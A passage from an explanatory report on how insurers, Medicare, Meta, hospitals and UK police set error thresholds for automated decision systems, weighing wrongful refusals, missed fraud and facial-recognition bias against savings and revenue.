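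Domain experts made this choice, giving up some quality in the notes for convenience. They may have been right, since a slightly worse scribe that doctors use can do more good than a better one they ignore. But nobody seems to have worked out what the difference in quality meant for patients. The panel ranked the notes instead of counting their errors, which doesn't show whether even the best product was good enough, because the ranking could have looked the same if every scribe had left out one drug allergy in twenty.

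The 90-day pilot had no fixed numerical targets either. McLeod weighed costs against doctors' opinions and the time they saved. Among the 23 clinicians in the analysis, time spent on notes fell by 28%. They also saw 8.5% more established patients and billed for more complex visits, which together would bring in an estimated $2,629 per clinician per month. Managers had said the time saved should reduce after-hours work, not go towards seeing more patients. The pilot had no comparison group, and the analysis covered only regular users, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the scribe.

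McLeod's process is still a good model for the early stages of a purchase. Blind scoring reduces the influence of a famous name, and difficult simulated cases show more about a product than a brochure does. A buyer could copy both, then also count serious errors and decide in advance how many it will accept.

### How American cities buy AI

Many purchases get much less attention than these. Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven cities (*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, 2025). They found that purchasing rules written long before modern AI still determine which tools a city examines and who examines them. Some tools never go through a formal tender, for instance because they cost too little to require one or because the vendor offers them free.

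A system's low price is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. The US military refers graver risks to more senior people, but a city that reviews only large purchases uses price to decide what senior people see. It could spend months reviewing an expensive payroll system while a free tool that helps decide which families a social worker visits goes into use without review.

### Paying for refusals: Medicare's WISeR pilot

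Payment terms can make one kind of error profitable for the vendor. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and some disabled people, started a six-year pilot called WISeR in six states on 1 January 2026. Private companies use AI and clinicians to decide whether Medicare should pay for treatments Medicare considers prone to waste, such as steroid injections for back pain. Doctors can ask for approval in advance; otherwise, the company reviews the claim after the treatment and before Medicare pays. A false positive is refusing a treatment that meets Medicare's rules, and a false negative is approving one that doesn't.

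The agency that runs Medicare, known as CMS, pays the companies a share of what their refusals save. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the formula for refusing a request made in advance:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends on the treatment in that area. The discount accounts for savings Medicare was already making, and equals the share of such claims that its contractors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's quality score. If the benchmark is $10,000 and the discount is 10%, a company with a top score earns $2,250 for a refusal and nothing for an approval. By contrast, Medicare pays its usual claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, according to Hanson in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

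The pilot has several safeguards. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a licensed clinician must review every refusal, and CMS audits the decisions. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The company earns at most one payment per patient and treatment, and loses it if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. Doctors who make at least 10 requests and get 90% of them approved can skip the reviews. CMS can also withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot.

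CMS argues that these rules reward getting the first decision right, because the company pays for every further review. Whether that works depends on the price of the treatment, and the incentive to refuse too much is strongest for expensive ones. Suppose each clinician's review costs the company $100, approvals cost it nothing extra, and the company wrongly refuses a $10,000 treatment. If the doctor gives up, the company is paid $2,250. If the doctor resubmits and wins, the company is paid nothing and has to cover two reviews. On these figures, wrong refusals are profitable unless doctors overturn more than about 91% of them. For a $500 treatment, the payment is only about $113, and wrong refusals lose money once doctors overturn about 6%.

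The quality multiplier does little to change this. A company that falls from the top score to the bottom one loses 10% of its payments, so it still comes out ahead if wrong refusals raise its number of paid refusals by more than about 11%. Losing the contract would cost it far more, but that would happen only if CMS audited enough cases to notice the errors and was willing to act on them. This does not show that any company refuses treatments for money, and the clinicians who review refusals have their own professional duties.

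In the programme's first year, CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies between January and March, Hanson reports. The New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit was three. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters. CMS told the Washington company that its "denial patterns" raised questions, and threatened to withhold payment from the Ohio company after its online portal missed a second deadline. The two companies whose replies are public mostly blamed a rushed start. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposes the way the programme works, obtained the letters by suing CMS. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, writes that the group's earlier batch of records includes reports of harm to patients. The warning letters do not show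 that anyone lost necessary care.

A study by Neprash and Barnett, summarised in Levin-Scherz's *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (2026), found that in the pilot's first six months, steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states and the other targeted treatments by about 20%. Use of treatments outside the pilot did not change significantly. The study cannot determine whether patients needed the care they did not get, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop*. Some of the drop may also reflect delays, or doctors who stopped requesting approval. To learn the error rate, CMS would have to get independent specialists to examine a random sample of refusals and approvals, and follow up patients whose doctors never applied.

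CMS also had a cheaper way to save money. Skin substitutes for wounds accounted for most of the spending on the targeted treatments and most of its growth, and their prices had risen sharply. In January CMS standardised what it pays for them across the country, and it expects this to cut spending on them by nearly 90% in 2026. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* concludes that this change will probably save far more than WISeR in the model's first year. A business case for an AI system should compare it with alternatives like this one, not just with doing nothing.

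The pilot's future is uncertain. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. In June a House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill containing it stalled. The temporary law that funds the government expires on 11 December.

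### What to write into the contract

A buyer has the most power over a vendor before signing. For the sepsis model whose risk the chief medical officer accepted in an earlier section, the main terms might look like this:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Error limits | The model misses at most 15% of sepsis cases and raises at most six false alarms for each correct one |
| Local test | Before the hospital commits to buying, the model must meet both limits on the records of 10,000 of its past patients |
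| Threshold | Only the chief medical officer may approve a change, and the vendor announces every update 30 days ahead |
| Monitoring | The vendor supplies every score each month, and the hospital pays its own staff to check a sample of patients |
| Leaving | If the model breaches a limit two quarters in a row, the hospital may leave without a fee and keep its data |

**Error limits.** The contract needs a separate limit for each type of error, because high overall accuracy means little when few patients are ill, as with the melanoma app in the first section. The limits must also apply at the same threshold. Otherwise the vendor could meet the limit on misses with a low threshold and the limit on false alarms with a high one.

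The hospital should test the model on local data that includes enough patients who are actually ill. Suppose a model misses 20% of sepsis cases when the limit is 15%. It would still pass a test with 20 sepsis cases about 41% of the time. With 200 cases, roughly the number among 10,000 patients, it would pass only about 4% of the time. A model that misses exactly 15% meets the limit but would fail almost half the time, so the hospital and the vendor should agree beforehand on what happens after a narrow failure. The hospital should keep the patients' outcomes from the vendor until the test is over, and the finance director should not enter a saving in the budget before then.

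A software update can change the model's scores so that the same threshold misses more cases. A rule that protects only the threshold setting is therefore too weak. The hospital should be able to repeat the test after an update and refuse the update if the model fails. It should also be able to change the threshold without paying the vendor for a new configuration, or people will put up with a bad threshold.

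**Payment.** A flat fee does not reward the vendor for raising more or fewer alarms. If the hospital wants to pay by results, it has to put a price on both missed cases and false alarms. For example, it could pay $190 for each sepsis case the model catches and deduct $10 for each false alarm. The vendor then gains from an alarm only if the patient's risk is above 5%, because 5% of $190 equals 95% of $10. The finance director's best threshold in the section on costs was also 5%. A clinician who thinks a miss is worse would ask for a higher payment per case caught. The WISeR formula has no comparable charge for each wrong refusal.

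**Monitoring.** Monitoring a sepsis tool takes staff time that a vendor's quote doesn't include, because somebody has to find out which patients really had sepsis. Seven of the ten NHS networks struggled to supply the data the programme wanted for measuring the tools' benefits, often because it came from several unconnected systems. A hospital should check before signing whether it can produce the figures its error limits depend on. If the vendor does the monitoring, the hospital should check the results against its own records, as McLeod did with the vendor's figures on time and billing. A named person has to be responsible for this. One radiologist told Goerss and colleagues that he or she assumed someone responsible had checked every program on the desktop.

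Natarajan and colleagues recommend renewing a tool only if it improves care over the existing way of working, which may mean people working without AI. They also advise hospitals to design the work so that another tool can replace the first without rebuilding everything around it. The right to cancel a contract is of little use if the hospital has nobody left to do the job. The X-ray hospital, for example, could cancel in a day but might need months to rehire radiologists. It should either keep enough radiologists or arrange in advance for another hospital to read its scans, and subtract the cost from the $600,000 in the business case.

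## Thresholds set to protect savings and revenue

The companies in Medicare's WISeR pilot earn a share of the money their refusals save. An insurer that pays for the care itself keeps all of the savings, and an advertising platform loses revenue whenever it bans an advertiser. Companies rarely publish how these financial incentives affect their thresholds, but internal documents from CVS and Meta show the effect in some detail.

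### CVS: what counted as a mistake

More than half of the people eligible for Medicare now get it through private insurers, under Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a set amount per member, so the insurer gains when members use less care. Doctors must ask the insurer's permission before some treatments, including "post-acute" care, which patients receive in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. In 2022 a stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 on average, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of home visits. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna.

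In 2019 CVS was developing a model to predict whether its staff would approve a request for inpatient care. The model would automatically approve the safest requests and leave the rest to people. CVS tested it at two threshold levels on past requests, including nearly half a million from Medicare Advantage members.

| | "Maximize savings" | "Maximize auto-approvals" |
|---|---|---|
| Which requests the model approves | Those where the reviewers' time saved always exceeds the expected medical cost of mistakes | More requests, up to the point where the two are equal |
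| "Mistake" rate | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Net result for CVS | Saving of about $3.6 million | Loss of more than $400,000 |

A "mistake" was an automatic approval that CVS staff thought should have been a refusal. The test therefore measured the model against the insurer's judgement, not against what the patient needed or Medicare's rules required. Suppose a reviewer refuses a woman a place in a nursing facility after a hip operation, and she wins on appeal. If CVS left the original refusal in its test data, an immediate approval by the model would count as a mistake.

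The calculation included only the reviewers' time saved and the medical cost of the mistakes. It left out the effect on patients whom reviewers wrongly refused or who waited in hospital for an answer. As far as the documents show, wrongful refusals were not considered in the choice between the two levels.

Putting a dollar value on the effect on patients could have changed the choice. The looser level added more than $8 million in medical costs but left CVS only about $4 million worse off, so it must have saved roughly $4 million in reviewers' time. It also approved about 3,000 more requests that staff would have refused (0.6% of half a million). If those approvals were worth an average of more than about $1,300 each to the patients, the looser level was better for CVS and patients combined. Some were probably worth nothing, since not everyone who asks for a facility needs one, while others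 might have decided whether somebody walked again. CVS could have asked independent clinicians to examine a sample.

There is a good case for the design because a model that can only approve is much safer for patients than one that can refuse. Compared with having people review everything, even the stricter level would have given some patients a faster answer and approved some requests that staff would have turned down. But this holds only if human review stays as good as before. In January 2019 CVS expected requests for surgery and other procedures in its Medicare division to grow by 16% that year, while the team reviewing them shrank from 242 people to 220. Without automation, each reviewer would have had about 28% more requests.

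Post-acute care did worst in the test, with a mistake rate of 5.2% at the stricter level, compared with 0.5% for ordinary hospital admissions. A later presentation suggested automatically approving 12.2% of Medicare Advantage requests, but only 2.0% of post-acute requests.

Figures from October 2022 help explain the gap. CVS estimated that automating 174,000 approvals would save at most $13.3 million, or about $76 each, and that 225,000 refusals had saved $2.5 billion, or about $11,100 each. On those averages, automatic approval saves money only if the chance that staff would refuse the request is below about 0.7%. The 2019 test implies a smaller loss per mistake, about $2,700, which would put the limit nearer 3%. In 2022 CVS refused about 20% of requests for skilled nursing facilities and 48% of those for inpatient rehabilitation, so few could have qualified. If staff had been stricter in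 the past, the model would send more requests back to them.

None of this shows that the threshold harmed a patient in those years. CVS used the model only to gather and analyse data until May 2023, and then applied it only to skilled nursing facilities. The company told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that only people, not its automated tools, could issue final denials. Those people could see the tools' recommendations, though CVS said it did not direct them to look. It also said it kept trying to approve more cases automatically. The documents are evidence of how CVS valued the two errors when it was planning. Although they come from a committee called Clinical Services and Platform Solutions, their calculations are purely financial.

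CVS applied similar reasoning to how many requests needed permission. By March 2022 it had "de-prioritized" a plan to reduce that number because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

### A savings target and a deadline

On 21 April 2021 a CVS vice president responsible for these reviews emailed colleagues after a meeting. The vice president had been asked to find $19.5 million in savings for the Medicare business in 2022 and to list, by the middle of the following week, "what we have to stop doing to meet this target". A colleague who attended the meeting added that "they" needed the list fast for "their bid", probably the one that insurers submit to Medicare each June.

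One suggestion was to deploy Post-Acute Analytics, an outside company's AI system for monitoring patients in nursing facilities. CVS expected it to reduce spending on their stays, and the projected saving was the largest of any idea the group produced. The tool had been on a list of possible projects since February, so the idea did not come from the target, though the target probably sped up the project. CVS began in Ohio and Kentucky and had approved the tool for 16 states by late 2022.

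CVS also raised its savings forecast, from an initial $10 million to $15 million over three years to $77.3 million seven months after the email. If the programme succeeded, CVS planned to set up a medical review team and judge the team partly by how much it reduced stays in nursing and rehabilitation facilities, so any doctor on it would have been a domain expert with a budget-holder's target. CVS ended the programme in 2023.

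As with Robodebt, the savings figure came before the evidence on errors. The emails that the subcommittee quotes set a figure for savings but include no estimate of how many patients might leave too early. A shorter stay can be good for a patient who is ready to go home, and hospitals and nursing facilities do sometimes keep people too long.

### UnitedHealthcare and Humana

UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, while its refusal rate for all care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. Based on the figures for each type of facility, annual refusals of post-acute care rose from about 22,000 to about 74,000, while requests grew by only about 27%.

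The company was automating its reviews in the same period. In early 2021 an internal committee considered a model that sorted requests into those it could approve and those it would pass to staff. In tests, reviews were faster and more requests were refused. According to the minutes, the extra refusals came from evidence against approval that reviewers had missed the first time. That may be correct, but a fair test would also look for missed evidence in the patient's favour, and there is no record of such a search in the quoted minutes. The committee tentatively approved the model a month later.

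UnitedHealthcare says that only people issued final denials. A company presentation from January 2022 described a care coordinator using an algorithm called nH Predict to "determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it suggested that the algorithm decided admissions. The timing of the increase doesn't show whether the algorithm caused it, because naviHealth, the sister company behind nH Predict, also took over managing post-acute care in 2021. New managers applying stricter rules by hand could have produced much of the increase.

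An insurer can make its reviewers stricter without any software. The documents don't show that a model was involved at Humana, but its refusal rate for long-term acute care hospitals, the most expensive kind of post-acute care, rose from 39.9% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2022, after training sessions that stressed the cost. The increase since 2019 was smaller, as the rate was 57.3% that year, before Humana relaxed its rules for the pandemic.

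Wrongful refusals cost insurers money when patients appeal. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to end in an appeal, with the stated aim of making the correct decision earlier. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suspects the effort targeted refusals that patients would contest rather than wrongful refusals in general. Few patients appeal, so an insurer that corrected only the contested cases would leave most of its wrongful refusals in place.

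In July 2026 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley returned to the matter in letters to CVS and Humana, citing two new reports by the health department's inspector general. Humana refused 13.5% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, more than twice its 2022 rate, according to the letter to Humana (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026). CVS reversed 98.2% of its initial refusals for these facilities, apparently meaning those that patients appealed, according to the letter to CVS (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026). That reversal rate casts doubt on the reliability of the first decisions, but it doesn't show that nearly all the refusals were wrong, because people tend to appeal when they have a strong case or new documents.

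The letter to CVS gives two refusal rates for inpatient rehabilitation, 80% and 50.7%, and doesn't reconcile them. The senators use the inspector general's data to question whether the insurers changed their practices after the 2024 report, but the data come from four months before the report appeared and cannot show this. The senators also asked both companies whether their policies still barred AI from making final denials, and what they had done to stop AI from unduly influencing their clinicians.

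### Meta: how bad is a wrongful ban?

Meta set a high threshold for giving up revenue, as CVS did for spending money. Its 95% threshold for banning advertisers, mentioned in the first section, comes from internal documents described in Reuters stories that the Pulitzer Prizes reproduce. Suspicious-looking advertisers who scored below the threshold had to pay more to win Meta's ad auctions.

A 95% threshold for a ban is best, by the threshold formula, if a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as a missed fraudster (0.95 / 0.05). Suppose Meta has 100 advertisers who each have a 90% chance of being fraudsters. Banning them all would stop about 90 fraudsters and hurt about 10 honest businesses, but under the 95% rule all 100 stay. If a wrongful ban costs an honest business $10,000, the rule makes sense only if a missed fraudster does no more than about $530 of harm.

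The surcharge lowers the implied ratio because suspects who avoid a ban are still penalized. If the surcharge prevents half of a fraudster's harm and costs an honest advertiser little, a 95% threshold implies a ratio of about 9.5 instead of 19. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the surcharge was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. That is evidence against the idea that Meta introduced the surcharge to make money from scammers, but the surcharge still costs Meta less than a ban because some suspects keep paying for ads.

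### The case for a high bar

If Instagram wrongly bans a small shop that finds most of its customers there, the shop could lose a season's sales while it tries to reach someone who can restore its account. The shop may never learn why the software flagged it. Honest businesses greatly outnumber fraudsters on most platforms, so a modest error rate can hurt many of them.

Fraudsters are hard to tell apart from the real businesses they imitate. In late 2024 Meta estimated internally that about 10% of its annual revenue, or $16 billion, came from ads for scams and banned goods. Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate ads. Meta later said that "real scams" might have made up 3% to 4% of its 2024 revenue, according to The Media Leader. The larger figure also included suspicious ads and ads from legitimate businesses that scammers seemed to have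 copied. If that is right, banning every advertiser behind the $16 billion would have removed many honest ones.

Bans are also easy for fraudsters to get around, which is another argument for using them sparingly. A person needs only an account to buy most ads on Meta's platforms, and opening one takes an email address or phone number, a name and a birthdate. A banned fraudster can open another account the same day, so a ban may prevent little fraud, but an honest business banned by mistake still loses its page, its followers and its history. Checking advertisers' identities would make each correct ban prevent more fraud, so the best threshold for a ban would be lower.

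Meta knew that universal identity checks would reduce scams. Its staff estimated that the checks would cost about $2 billion to introduce, and that blocking unverified advertisers would lose the company up to 4.8% of its revenue. Meta decided not to introduce the checks unless lawmakers required them. This weakens the argument based on bans being ineffective, since Meta had a way to make bans work better and declined to pay for it.

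A ratio of 19 is also hard to defend as an average. A fraudster who spends $1,000 on ads presumably expects to take more than $1,000 from victims. For the ratio to hold, an honest business with the same advertising budget would have to lose over $19,000 from a wrongful ban. That could happen if the ban lasted for months, but most businesses can appeal or advertise elsewhere. Some frauds are also very large. US authorities seized $214 million from the promoters of one stock scam that found its victims through Facebook and Instagram ads.

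Meta's treatment of its largest customers is even harder to explain as concern for honest small businesses. According to a 2024 document, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Part of the difference may be fair, because a company that runs 100,000 ads will attract more mistaken flags than one that runs 50. A threshold based on the share of an advertiser's ads that broke the rules would account for that without favouring advertisers for spending more.

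### A limit on lost revenue

In a February 2025 document, Meta told the team that vetted suspicious advertisers not to take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of the year, or about $135 million. The manager in charge urged caution, writing "We have specific revenue guardrails," and explained that the limit covered both scam ads and "benign" ads blocked by mistake.

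This limit works differently from a cost ratio. Suppose the team bans the 100 advertisers from the earlier example, who spend $10,000 each in the period. The bans use up $1 million of the allowance, $900,000 of it from fraudsters. The threshold formula counts stopping those 90 fraudsters as a benefit, but the allowance counts it as a cost, just like banning the 10 honest businesses, so even a detector that banned only fraudsters would run out of allowance.

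The $135 million allowance would also run out quickly. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads it thought carried higher legal risk, and the allowance would cover only about 4% of that, even if the team made no mistakes.

Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, but the manager's wording suggests that the team treated it as one. Both could be true, since a finance department's forecast can easily become a rule by the time it reaches the people it affects. Either way, someone whose job was to catch fraud was passing on a financial limit, as the vice president at CVS had done.

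Meta also set targets for the share of its revenue that comes from ads for scams, banned goods and illegal gambling. It put that share at 10.1% for 2024 and wanted to cut it to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% a year later and 5.8% in 2027. Few companies state so precisely how much of a problem they will tolerate. The targets are based on Meta's income from the ads, not the victims' losses, so a scammer who spends little on ads to reach a few pensioners and takes their savings barely adds to the total.

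### The China team

In 2024 Meta sold more than $18 billion of advertising to businesses in China, where the government bans Meta's platforms but lets businesses advertise abroad. Meta calculated that about 19% of this revenue came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special anti-fraud team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year.

The team then had to pause its work, which a document from late 2024 attributes to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg). Meta disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, and shelved other measures that had worked in tests. By mid-2025 the share had risen back to about 16%.

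Stone said Meta had always meant the team to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered it disbanded and had told staff to step up efforts against scams worldwide, including in China. Meta reimposed the freeze on new agencies in late 2024 because so many of them broke the rules, and its systems blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners over 18 months. Stone later said Meta had stopped trying to bring Chinese ads into line with the rest of the world so that it could focus on the most serious risks to users everywhere. That is a legitimate reason to move staff if the other work prevents more harm.

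Even so, the episode shows that the figure was not stuck at 19% because of the technology. Specialists halved it within months, and it rose again after they left. There was no comparison group, and fraudsters' habits may have changed, but the fall and later rise together are stronger evidence of the specialists' effect than the fall alone would be.

It was also expensive, since ten percentage points of $18 billion is $1.8 billion a year, or about 1.1% of Meta's total revenue in 2024. That is about seven times the share allowed for all enforcement in the February document. The real loss would have been smaller, because when Meta removes one bidder from an auction, it sells the space to the next bidder.

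Cost came up again in May 2025, when staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. Most of the spending came through large Chinese agencies with special protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts that had run only $2.8 million of the ads, and first wanted to check that the colleagues responsible for advertising growth did not object. Stone said the figures were not final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

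The protection was a form of human review. If the software flagged an ad from one of these agencies, the ad kept running until a person had looked at it, which could take days or never happen. The review protected honest advertisers from the software's errors, but staff noted that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach huge numbers of people. At CVS, a person also reviewed uncertain requests, but patients went without the care while they waited. Both companies handled cases awaiting review in the way that cost the company less.

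### When a government sets the price

Taiwan changed Meta's incentives by threatening to fine it for missed scams. Regulators told Meta to verify every advertiser or pay $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company complied. If, for example, wrongly rejecting an honest ad costs Meta $1,000, the $180,000 fine means it should reject any unverified ad with more than about a 0.6% chance of being a scam.

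In Meta's own tests, verification reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's government reports a 96% fall in investment scam ads, but it had also introduced other measures, including its own ad-scanning system. Much of the fraud moved elsewhere, because Meta's software showed the blocked ads to people in other countries instead, where Taiwan's fine did not apply.

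In November 2024, Meta's staff wrote that revenue from the legally riskier scam ads, about $7 billion a year, almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement". In another document, Meta anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. Stone denied that Meta's policy was to act only when forced.

In 2026 Meta moved towards the checks it had resisted. Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) sets a goal for verified advertisers to bring in 90% of advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. The other 10% is to come from low-risk businesses such as family-run shops, according to EMARKETER's *Meta expands advertiser verification amid scam concerns*. This seems a sensible way to spare small firms the burden of verification, provided fraudsters cannot easily pass as family-run shops.

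Lawsuits have multiplied too. In May, Santa Clara County in California accused Meta of charging likely scammers a premium instead of stopping them, according to the law firm BLB&G's announcement, *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta’s Role* (2026). Rhode Island made a similar complaint in October and wants Meta to hand over its profits from the ads (Stanciuc's *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (2026)). In September, Meta asked a court to dismiss one such suit, arguing that its terms of service never promised the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users (MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026)). Meta has a point, since no threshold would stop every scam, but a company can still stop many more than it does.

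The largest threat comes from the European Union. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had broken EU law by failing to protect users from scam ads (Xcelcor, *What did the EU find about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram?*, 2026). It called for better verification of advertisers and easier ways to report scams (Abdullahi, *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*, 2026). Meta can still reply, and the Commission has not set a fine. The maximum is 6% of turnover (Markovic, *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads on Facebook*, 2026). On Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that would be nearly $10 billion, more than a year's income from scam ads. Meta's staff had expected the income from these ads to exceed any settlement.

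## Thresholds set by the people who use or study the system

Even when the finance department doesn't set the threshold, specialists can disagree about where it should be because they care about different errors. British police chiefs moved a threshold twice within about a month for this reason. As far as the published documents show, neither side argued about money.

### A month at a higher threshold

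The Police National Database holds about 19 million police custody photos. To identify someone in a CCTV or doorbell picture, an officer can search the database with face recognition software, which scores how similar each stored face is and lists those above a threshold. A trained operator compares the faces by eye and passes a likely match to an investigating officer, who must find other evidence before acting. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. A false positive is a listed person who isn't the one in the picture, and a false negative is a suspect whose photo is in the database but isn't listed.

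In September 2024 police chiefs learned that tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, had found their facial recognition software more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) raised the threshold, which greatly reduced this bias. The share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained about the lost leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. Wilding and Boffey describe these events in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, drawing on council documents, one of which recorded "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

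At 25,000 searches a month, that fall means about 10,500 fewer searches returning a match to follow up. The harm depended on how many of the lost matches identified the right person.

### What the laboratory measured

The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos. In some searches the volunteer's own photo was in the database and the software should have found it. In others it was not, so any match was wrong. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives these results:

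| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong match, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black women was almost 100 times the 0.1% rate for white women. That ratio is imprecise because 0.1% is probably only one or two searches, but the gap is far too large to be chance. The rate for Black men was 0.4%, so an average for all Black people hides how high the rate was for Black women.

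Wrong matches harm the people in the database, since the software usually suggests someone of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the picture. A Black woman arrested once, years ago, is therefore more likely than a white woman to be flagged as a possible suspect in a crime she had nothing to do with.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the wrong matches for everyone but created a different imbalance. The software then found 99% of the Asian men it should have found and only 83% of the Black men. When the software misses a guilty man, the harm falls on his victims rather than on him.

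The table also shows the trade-off in lowering the threshold. Suppose police run 10,000 searches and the right person is in the database for half of them. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds the right person in 275 more searches and returns a wrong match in 10 more. Going from 0.85 to 0.80 finds 80 more of the right people and adds 125 searches with a wrong match. Going from 0.80 to 0.75 finds 25 more and adds 520, which is hard to defend unless dismissing a wrong match is quick and nearly harmless.

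The Home Office and the NPCC have refused to say which threshold the police use now. But the Home Office says that, at the police's setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where there is a match to find. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

### Were the lost leads any good?

By the laboratory's figures, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 loses only 7% of the right people. It is therefore puzzling that three-quarters of the possible matches disappeared, as the forces complained.

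One explanation is that most of them were wrong. Suppose the higher threshold found 92% of the right people and produced no wrong matches, as a threshold of 0.90 did in the laboratory. Then the right person would have been in the database for only about 15% of searches, and nearly three-quarters of the searches that returned matches at the old threshold would have returned only strangers. This is plausible because the real database is about 100 times the size of the test one and contains many more people who look alike.

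The other explanation is that the laboratory's pictures were clearer than the ones police often have. The volunteers posed for cameras or took selfies, whereas a burglar on CCTV may be blurred and looking at the floor. The right person then gets a lower score, and a high threshold removes real leads. If every possible match had been correct, the change would have prevented the police from identifying three-quarters of the suspects they could otherwise have identified this way.

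The truth is presumably somewhere in between, and it is the most important fact in the dispute. The police could find it out by rerunning a few hundred old searches at both thresholds, using cases where the investigation later established who was in the picture. The council's documents, as Wilding and Boffey report them, give the number of leads but not how many were good.

### The defence, and who was not told

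Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the database for the NPCC, said the decision to go back "was not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm, DESIblitz reports. In its defence, the Home Office points to human review. Two people look at every possible match, which counts as intelligence and not as evidence, and the police have reissued their training and guidance. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

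This is a reasonable defence if the reviewers are good at the task, but the task is hard because the software selects strangers who look like the suspect. The laboratory did not test the reviewers. The police inspectorate later found that officers had sometimes relied too heavily on a possible match without enough other checks, and that forces did not always record their searches, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. Nobody can count the people wrongly drawn in by a search that was not recorded. Reports of wrongful arrests also leave out people whom police questioned and let go. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports that the elected commissioners who oversee police forces said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design".

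The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. That is well above the earlier 56%, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

The ICO, the data protection regulator, heard about the bias only in late November 2025, about 14 months after the police chiefs did. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls the delay disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. As a result, the people who wanted more leads could make their case in October 2024, before the regulator responsible for the rights of those in the database knew there was a decision to make.

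### Better software

Some of this conflict came from old software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the database was running a 2020 version that the manufacturer had since updated several times. Police chiefs were choosing between two kinds of error, and a newer system might have reduced both.

The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. In the laboratory's tests, it found the right person every time and returned no wrong matches in any group across a range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. These results probably won't hold completely in real use, because real pictures are worse and the real database is larger, so somebody will still have to choose a threshold.

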